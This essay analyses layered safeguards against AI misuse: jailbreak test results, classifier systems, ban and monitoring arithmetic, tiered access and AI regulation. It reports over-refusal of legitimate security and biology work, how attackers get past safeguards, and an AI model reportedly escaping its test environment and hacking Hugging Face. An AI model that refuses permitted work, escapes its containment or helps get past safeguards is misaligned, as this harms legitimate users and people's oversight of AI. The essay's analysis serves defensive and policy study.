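Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layers against attacks that adapted to each defence. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. One safeguard, a separate classifier, cut this to 3% on its own. All seven together cut it to 2%, but the difference between 3% and 2% is too small for the experiment to confirm.

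The classifier had provided nearly all the protection, so the researchers removed it and tested the other six safeguards. Based on each safeguard's individual results, they would have expected 47% of attacks to get past all six, but 57% did when they attacked the combined system. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. Several of the weaker safeguards hardly reacted to the attacks, so they added little to any combination.

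Even the strong classifier's performance depended on the kind of attack. Another method, with one-thirtieth of the search budget, got past it in 19% of attacks. The exact percentages probably don't apply to current commercial systems, since Vicuna is small and was never well protected. But combining separate test results made this system look safer than it was, so developers of layered systems need to attack the assembled system as well as its parts.

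### Many attempts and many accounts

So far the arithmetic has covered a single attempt. If a system lets through 0.8% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

This attacker therefore has a 55% chance of getting past a system that stops more than 99% of attempts. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Someone who keeps trying versions of one bad idea will succeed less often, and someone who learns from failed attempts will succeed more often.

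Monitoring can change this result without blocking any more requests. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. On any attempt, he succeeds with probability 0.008 and gets banned with probability 0.992 × 0.05, or 0.0496. Otherwise he tries again. His chance of succeeding before a ban is

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0496) ≈ 0.14

A monitor that responds to only one failed attempt in twenty can cut an attacker's chance of success from 55% to 14%. The monitor belongs in the system even though it would look useless in a test that counted only blocked requests.

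This protection weakens each time a banned user returns with a new account. With five accounts, the attacker's chance of success rises to 53%, and with ten it reaches 78%. On average, he will need about seven accounts to succeed. If each account requires only a new email address that costs $1, bans add about $7 to the price of an attack. If each requires a stolen identity that costs $300, bans add more than $2,000, and he risks being caught with every purchase. If an identity check stops him from opening another account, his chance stays at 14%.

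Identity checks and monitoring are more useful together than separately. Without monitoring, a company has no reason to ban a user who is misusing its system, and without identity checks, a banned user can return with a new account. A company that considers either measure alone may conclude that it isn't worth the effort.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more detailed tests of a layered system than any other leading developer. In the version Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, one classifier checked requests and another checked answers as the model produced them. The researchers trained both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. To cover a new danger, they could revise the list and generate new examples.

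Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, none of them got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with about the same detail as an unguarded model.

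The prototype refused too many legitimate requests to be practical for everyday use. Anthropic therefore built a second version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks instead of human ones. The guarded model refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The human testing results and the small increase in refusals therefore come from different systems.

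A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported on a similar two-classifier system and three successors. Anthropic's researchers had found weaknesses in checking requests and answers separately, and concluded that a classifier should read each answer together with its request. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can defeat layered safeguards with attacks aimed at each layer.

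In the new tests, participants sought answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a method as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The table lists a method as a universal jailbreak if it did this for all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
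|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computing, because the model has already done most of it. When the probe rates an exchange as potentially harmful, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier also evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the system flagged one request in 2,000.

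The combination was much better at detecting jailbreaks than either detector alone. Combining two ordinary classifiers helped less, and their scores were more closely correlated. This agrees with Yang's finding, for rules and judges, that a second detector helps more if it works differently from the first.

However, the arrangement gives up some depth to save money. The classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't catch an attack that the probe misses. If both checked every exchange, either could catch attacks that the other missed. Anthropic addresses this by making the probe more sensitive. The extra false alarms would annoy users if the probe could refuse requests by itself, but here they usually lead only to a second check by the classifier.

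#### How strong the evidence is

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four. But they made far fewer attempts than on the oldest system. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of three to four serious flaws, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The chance of finding no universal jailbreak would have been about 32%. These calculations assume that attempts on the different systems are comparable, which is only roughly true. The results suggest that the final system is stronger than the oldest one, but they can't establish by how much.

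The reduction in computing is much clearer. The final system needed less than a twentieth of what the oldest one did, so a company has less financial reason to leave such protection out.

A bounty programme can also miss a universal jailbreak. Participants found none for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues add that this took substantial effort and automated tools. Few low-skilled attackers could do the same, so the result is respectable for a partial safeguard. Anthropic was testing its own product, although outside testers from FAR.AI also failed to find a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with the fixed attacks they tried.

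### When another layer does not help

A layer adds little protection when it fails together with the existing ones. Chris Leong, a reader of OscarD's essay, compares this to lining up six children in front of a tank and calling it defence in depth. The comparison fits a powerful attacker facing several weak classifiers, but it is too harsh for most other cases, because partly overlapping layers can still help. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second layer reduces successful attacks if it blocks anything that the first lets through.

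Adding layers also makes a system more complex. OscarD argues that extra parts make the whole harder to understand and give attackers more connections to exploit. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, for example, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a programming error caused the service to keep sending a little more text after each flag. Layers can also interfere with one another in ways that affect legitimate users, and their false positives add up, as a later section explains.

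The best reply to this objection is to test the connections between layers as well as the layers themselves, which is how Anthropic found its error. Complexity is also a reason to prefer a few very different layers to many similar ones.

#### Diluted responsibility

Extra layers can also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites might make the sites less secure, because the guards may share a common failure, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn agreed that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect each other's performance. A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

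When a company adds a safeguard, the people responsible for its other safeguards might become less careful. A team may release a weak output classifier because it expects the account monitors to catch whatever gets through, while the monitoring team assumes that the classifier has already caught most harmful outputs.

When one layer passes a problem to another, the result can depend heavily on whether the second layer acts. In Yang's experiment, one AI judge asked for a human review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions instead of blocking or allowing them. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if a person reviews and stops those actions, and 9.8% if nobody does. A company therefore needs to know that somebody is responsible for the reviews and has time to do them before it counts such a judge as a strong layer.

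Responsibility was also unclear at Fukushima. According to Gil, Japan had split regulation of its plants among several bodies, and it was not always obvious which had authority. Operators, regulators and the government also all believed the plants were too safe for such an accident to happen.

#### Money better spent elsewhere

A company with a limited budget may have to choose between adding a layer and improving an existing one. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the separate classifier stopped nearly everything that all seven layers did together, so the money for the other six could instead have gone into improving the classifier. OscarD suggests that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, faster vaccine testing and approval might have been a better investment than the many layers of masks, distancing and contact tracing. A very small team may also achieve more by concentrating on one problem.

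Another reader of the essay, zeshen, objects that safety engineers don't see this as a choice between one strong barrier and several weak ones, because even an excellent barrier can fail and should have a backup. OscarD replies that money is limited and somebody still has to decide how to divide it.

A single layer that misses 1% of attacks is far better than three layers that each miss 20% and share the 5% weakness from the earlier example, since those three together let through 5.4%. It is slightly worse than three layers that each miss 20% but fail independently, which let through 0.8%. So one strong layer is usually a better choice than several similar weak ones.

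But the 1% figure may be wrong, because testing can miss a serious flaw. If there is a 5% chance that someone discovers a technique that makes the strong layer useless, its expected miss rate is about 6%. Adding an unrelated layer that misses 20% of attacks brings this down to about 1.2%. Even a mediocre second layer is worth having, because it offers protection when the developer has overestimated the first.

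## What safeguards cost legitimate users

Anderljung and Hazell describe a misuse–use trade-off, in which nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. A safeguard can turn away someone who means no harm, and the losses can spread beyond that person. If academics lose access to the leading models, for instance, they can do less to find those models' faults.

Safeguards can also benefit honest users. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it. Few people would tolerate that much spam, so filtering is worthwhile even if it occasionally loses a legitimate message.

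### Targetedness

Targetedness is how much misuse a measure stops for each legitimate use it blocks. Anderljung and Hazell compare the two as percentages:

targetedness = % of the harm from misuse prevented / % of the value of legitimate use lost

(Their verbal definition inverts this fraction, but their formula gives it as written here.) A measure that prevents half the harm and destroys 5% of the legitimate value has a targetedness of 10.

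High targetedness alone doesn't justify a measure, because legitimate use may be worth far more in total than the harm from misuse. Anderljung and Hazell therefore multiply targetedness by the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use, which gives the harm prevented for each unit of value lost. If the result is above 1, the measure does more good than damage, leaving aside what it costs to build.

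According to a 2023 prediction, filters on image generators would most likely produce many more false positives than correct blocks. The main reason is that misuse is rare.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. Each day it blocks 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones, so roughly one in a thousand blocked requests is malicious.

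This classifier is decent. Its targetedness is 95 if every blocked request is a total loss to the person who sent it. Nearly all its blocks are still mistakes, because honest requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one. Even if it wrongly blocked only one honest request in 2,000, it would block 5,000 honest requests a day, and only about one block in 54 would be correct. One in 2,000 is about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged in their December 2025 trial.

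Whether 100,000 wrongful blocks a day are too many depends on how much each one costs the user. If each block wastes $1 worth of the user's time, the classifier prevents more harm than it causes when the average malicious request it stops would have done more than about $1,050 of damage. A request that brings someone closer to a biological weapon could easily do that much damage, but a request for an insulting limerick would not. A company can reduce the loss to users by passing blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If the weaker model's answer is nearly as good and the user loses only 10 cents, the threshold drops to about $105.

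Error rates per request also understate how often users run into wrongful blocks. If each request has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a programmer whose AI agent sends 100 requests in an afternoon has a 63% chance of at least one such block. In practice the errors cluster by subject, so a virologist is blocked much more often than a poet.

Extra layers add their own mistakes. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of honest requests can together block almost 3%:

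1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297

That figure assumes that the layers' mistakes are unrelated. If all three layers block the same honest requests, the total stays at 1%. In the invented service, three unrelated layers would stop nearly all of the 100 malicious requests rather than 95, but would block about 297,000 honest ones rather than 100,000. Each additional malicious request stopped would therefore mean blocking about 40,000 more honest ones. A company could sharply reduce false positives by blocking a request only when two layers flag it, but an attacker would then need to get past only one of the two.

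### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose to accept more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get past Fable 5's classifiers, so they also block requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this range of requests a "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

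For computer security, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual-use work, such as breaking into a client's network with permission, is part of many security professionals' jobs.
- Low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other available tools can also find, mostly helps defenders.
- Benign work includes debugging, installing patches and reading logs.

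Anthropic designed the classifiers to block the first two groups. The classifiers also block much of the third, which overlaps heavily with the safety margin, and they mistakenly block some benign requests.

A margin limits what a small jailbreak can achieve. For example, requests might have danger scores from 0 to 100 and become harmful at 70. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, a trick that makes requests look 15 points safer lets through harmful requests with scores below 85. If it blocks everything from 50 up, the same trick lets through only requests below 65, none of them harmful. A 40-point trick would still let through harmful requests, with scores below 90.

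Real requests have no such score, and a universal jailbreak may defeat the classifier however wide the margin. The argument also depends on the developer correctly judging which requests are harmless. Anthropic considers the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June minor because they reached only the margin or borderline requests. That judgement was at issue in that month's dispute with the US government.

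#### What the margin costs

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. When they did, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. Getting an answer from an older model is much less of a nuisance than a refusal. But the 5% figure is an average over all users, and a security engineer will trigger the safeguards far more often than a tax adviser.

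Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to the bypass that led to the government's order. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The burden on legitimate users fell again in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its programming tool should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a policy change rather than more accurate detection, because Anthropic now lets the model look for software flaws, but not write programs that exploit them.

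The safeguards still reduce performance somewhat. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, the model scored 55.8% as Fable 5.1 and 60.9% as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. The stricter safeguards therefore reduced the number of tasks the model completed by about one-twelfth.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

Fable 5's margin was widest in biology. At launch, the classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to the weaker model, even everyday ones about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this decision by arguing that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that dangerous biology is hard to distinguish from useful biology. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, was developed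 by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose to release it with a crude one.

On 7 August, two months after the launch, the company replaced that classifier. It rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden subjects to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

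That is a large improvement for users, but the figure could also reflect weaker protection, because a classifier that missed more dangerous requests would trigger less often too. Anthropic says it checked this separately and found that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use requests.

Most of the benefit went to patients, students and healthcare workers. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. At the end of August, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in a special access programme. The wait mattered to these scientists because Anthropic's own protein designers had found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold.

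### The "safety penalty"

Security staff also complain that safeguards deny them help that attackers can get elsewhere. Bianco (2026) makes this argument in *The safety penalty*, written for Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco. When a model mistakes an analyst's question for an attacker's and refuses to answer, the analyst has to do the work by hand, perhaps while an intruder is still in the network. Attackers avoid this delay by downloading a model that doesn't refuse, so on this view safeguards mainly slow down the people they are supposed to protect.

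In Bianco's example, from July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model with its guardrails deliberately removed for a test escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. By his account, the cloud model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so few other victims could have switched as easily.

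*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusals were most common for some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help strengthening a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to analyse logs.

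The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Some of the gap may exist because people mention permission mainly when they ask for something sensitive. But when the researchers removed the statements of permission from those same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the wording itself seems to have caused some refusals. This may affect an AI agent working for a security team more than it would a person, since the agent's instructions often state its authority and it may not be able to rephrase a request.

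These numbers describe models from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals, so the rates don't carry over to current systems. The underlying difficulty remains, because a model that ignores all typed claims of permission will refuse some people who are telling the truth, but trusting every claim would make it trivial to deceive.

#### The developers' reply

Anthropic replies that it doesn't intend to block most defensive work. It lists investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software, the tasks in the complaint, as benign uses, and treats blocks on them as errors to reduce. The company thinks Fable should be free to find flaws that many available models can find. It wants to block only the automatic writing of exploits and help that goes beyond what attackers can get elsewhere. For now, it also blocks high-risk professional work, until it can identify trustworthy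 users.

Anthropic has also announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

Both sides have a point, but about different capabilities. Where an open-weight model is already good enough for an attack, refusing to help a defender does almost nothing to stop attackers, and the complaint is justified. Bianco also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that once made the refusals worth tolerating. In hacking, however, they still trail the leading closed models by around five months, so an attacker who switches to one loses some capability. Defenders can download open-weight models too. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. This is sensible advice whoever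 is right about the safeguards, but a small hospital may lack the money and skill to follow it.

### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

Developers' main answer to the complaint is tiered access, which relaxes the safeguards for vetted users. This can improve targetedness without any change to the classifier. Suppose security professionals send 60% of the honest requests that the invented service blocks, and hijacked professional accounts send two of its 100 malicious requests. If the company exempts verified professionals, wrongful blocks fall from 100,000 a day to 40,000, while the classifier stops 93 malicious requests instead of 95. The exemption is an excellent choice unless those two requests are among the most dangerous.

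In April 2026, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI offered its cyber tools more widely to users who passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the organisations Anthropic added in June included power, water and healthcare companies.

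Security teams can now apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers:

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
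| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation. Approval covers an organisation's own systems, and the organisation must apply separately to do work for customers. Even approved users may have some permitted requests refused.

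Members also give up some privacy. A security team's requests can contain a client's secrets or details of unpatched flaws, and Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. It does this to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives, and the records may later serve as evidence. *Cyber Safeguards*, a help page for the programming tool Cursor, warns that the tool's privacy mode doesn't apply to models with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention and plans a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage.

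#### Who is left out

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, excludes some honest users. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a subscription, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. It doesn't offer the programme in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a refusal. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, so even independent researchers who pass every check still face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest and best models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

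Anthropic excludes free accounts, and individuals can't apply for its two higher tiers. Firms can't yet get approval for products that let customers send their own requests to the model. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only American organisations could get access. These rules tend to favour large, established companies in rich countries, although a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need access just as much.

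Choosing who gets access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm that waits months for approval may lose customers to a rival that already has it. Public criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem, but publishing every detail of the checks would help impostors prepare.

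#### Stolen and borrowed credentials

A verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one because it has weaker safeguards. An attacker might steal an employee's login, bribe an insider, rent access from an approved firm, or set up a plausible company and apply. Attackers already create fake accounts in bulk; Anthropic says that people who copy its models' abilities to train rival systems often use thousands of them.

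The companies designed their rules to make such abuse harder. OpenAI's physical keys hold a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Anthropic limits the life of some access keys to seven days and caps the number of users in its higher tiers. Both companies forbid approved users from sharing their access.

Verification can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Even a check that works perfectly establishes only a user's identity and occupation on the day they applied. Users may later change jobs or become malicious, so companies still have to monitor them after verification.

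## How safeguards give law something to act on

Account monitoring helps a company decide whom to ban, and its records also give police and regulators evidence when safeguards fail to stop a crime. If a verified user turns out to be an extortionist, the police can learn who he is, what he asked for and how often he tried to get around a refusal. A regulator can learn whether the company acted on its own alerts.

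### Intervention points and chokepoints

An intervention point is a place in the chain from model to harm where a regulator can impose a duty, gather evidence or stop an activity. A chokepoint is an intervention point that everyone has to pass, like the only bridge over a river, where a guard can check every traveller. A speed camera is an intervention point but not a chokepoint, because drivers who know about it can take another road. It still catches many other drivers, and each photograph is evidence.

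A hosted model is rarely a chokepoint for misuse, because an attacker can often download an open-weight model instead. Governments have tried to create stricter control through measures such as export controls on a model, which a later section covers. But regulation can work without being perfect, as Lessig argued about the internet, and a regulator who waits for a chokepoint will miss many chances to intervene.

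Even a safeguard that can be beaten can create four things the law needs. Suppose a company checks users' identities before its model will help them with virology. An impostor with a stolen passport may get through, but the company now has a duty to run the check, and its records show which passport he used. Because he visibly evaded the check by using a stolen document, he can't easily claim that he reached the material by accident. And if the company's check was much weaker than its competitors', a court can use theirs as a standard to judge it by.

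These advantages have limits. A duty matters only if the law can reach the company, and records are useful only if somebody keeps and reads them. Evasion shows that a person knew about a restriction but not why they got around it, since curious users and safety researchers do the same. Most of these advantages also disappear when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer.

### Duties to have, test and describe safeguards

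The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, fills in the details. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to only a small number of developers, according to the European Commission. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that following the code gives a company a presumption of conformity with the corresponding parts of the Act. Under the code's terms, though, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show compliance another way.

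The code assumes that safeguards can fail. Companies that sign it must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks. When they decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for attackers getting around the safeguards. Before release, they must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes every safeguard and its limitations, as well as the conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A company therefore breaches the code if it hides a known weakness from the AI Office, but not necessarily if someone jailbreaks its model.

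The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. The law doesn't specify how strong the safeguards must be, but it makes it illegal for a company to violate its own framework, so the state can enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise.

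A company could respond by promising less, but it would then have to publish the weaker framework within 30 days and justify the change, so its customers and competitors would at least notice.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
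| Standard for safeguards | Robust enough to keep the risk acceptable | Whatever the company's own framework promises |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

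The penalties differ greatly for a large company. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in turnover could save $5 million by skipping its safeguard tests, and has a 20% chance of being caught. In California, the expected fine for one violation is at most $200,000, so the fine alone wouldn't deter it. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover is $300 million, so the expected fine could reach $60 million. A real company would also worry about its reputation and multiple violations, and neither regulator has to impose the maximum.

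Both sets of rules also account for counterfactual risk. SB 53 excludes risks from information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. The EU code exempts a model from its rules against theft if a more capable open-weight model already exists.

#### What counts as an incident

Suppose an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak for biology, and nobody has yet used it to cause harm. A company that has signed the EU code must consider whether its case for releasing the model still holds. If the jailbreak seriously undermines that case, the company must update its report to the AI Office. In California, the discovery alone is not a reportable incident.

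SB 53 mainly requires reports of incidents that have already caused harm. These are death or injury resulting from a loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The only reportable incident that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

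The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models, an accident rather than misuse, tested this definition. California decided that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it. OpenAI once opposed the law but now wants it to cover models during training and testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change would require developers to watch for models that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

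The EU code already has a lower threshold. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. They must also explain what caused the incident, including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. A regulator that receives many such reports can see which safeguards fail most often, which is hard to learn from a few disasters.

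#### Paperwork and verification

A company can publish a framework and then ignore it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection, since it requires a framework to describe how the company approaches outside assessment but doesn't require an outside audit.

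SB 53 gives insiders some protection. Developers may not punish employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whistleblowers can reveal that a company skipped a test, but they are less likely to expose a test that is too easy when everyone at the company believes it is adequate.

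In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims. They accept that California still needs better assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Until it has them, the law relies more on trusting companies' claims than on verifying them.

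The EU code gives officials more to check by requiring companies to submit at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. This makes it harder to present a poor test as a good one. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that leaving so much to companies' discretion could weaken the rules, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to enforce them.

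#### Developers out of reach

Legal duties such as publishing a safety framework fall on AI developers rather than attackers, so another objection, that only law-abiding companies will comply, is partly a misunderstanding. Criminals who would never publish a framework themselves may still use a model from a company that has to.

The objection applies more strongly to developers outside the law's reach or below its thresholds. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, though collecting a fine from a foreign developer with no European office could be difficult. SB 53 covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less, the law will not cover those models, so California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year.

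New York and Illinois have nevertheless enacted similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published frameworks, but notes that the US federal government has opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI.

### Laws against evasion

A law can also punish people for getting around a safeguard. The best-known precedent is section 1201 of the 1998 US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects digital locks on films, music and software. The section, as published in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A second ban, reproduced in Duke Law's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen*, covers making or selling tools designed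 mainly for circumvention.

A lock can meet the "effectively" requirement even after someone has broken it. PolicyRisk's *Title 17, §1201* explains that the word applies when a lock normally requires the owner's code, key or process. In 2000, a federal court in New York considered the encryption on DVDs, which programmers had broken the year before. The defendants argued that such weak encryption could not be effective. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the law would then protect only the locks that didn't need protection.

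In 2004, a court ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and the company soon closed. DVD encryption was still broken, and people with more skill or determination carried on copying with programs they found online. But the ban kept an easy, supported product away from ordinary customers, so the law created friction after the technical safeguard had failed.

#### Why section 1201 hardly covers jailbreaks

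Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act is a poor fit for AI because it protects access to copyrighted works. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon receives new text, and in general nobody owns the copyright in text that a machine wrote. A developer might argue that the model itself is the protected work, but reading its answers doesn't give the user access to its weights.

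According to vLex's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a claim under section 1201 doesn't require proof that anyone infringed copyright, and violating the section for profit can be a crime. The lock must still protect a copyrighted work. In 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against a requested exemption for some research on generative AI, concluding that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201.

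The American law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), may not cover a customer who misuses a chatbot he is allowed to use. The Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation, or who reach parts of it that are off limits to them. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken this law when he took money to look up a licence plate, because he was entitled to use the database. The same reasoning may protect the chatbot customer, but an attacker who steals someone else's account has a much weaker defence.

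#### Terms of use

Companies also forbid misuse in their terms of use, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that these terms are difficult to enforce in court. The first reason it gives is that a licence is permission to use something that belongs to someone else, and AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' outputs and may have none in the weights.

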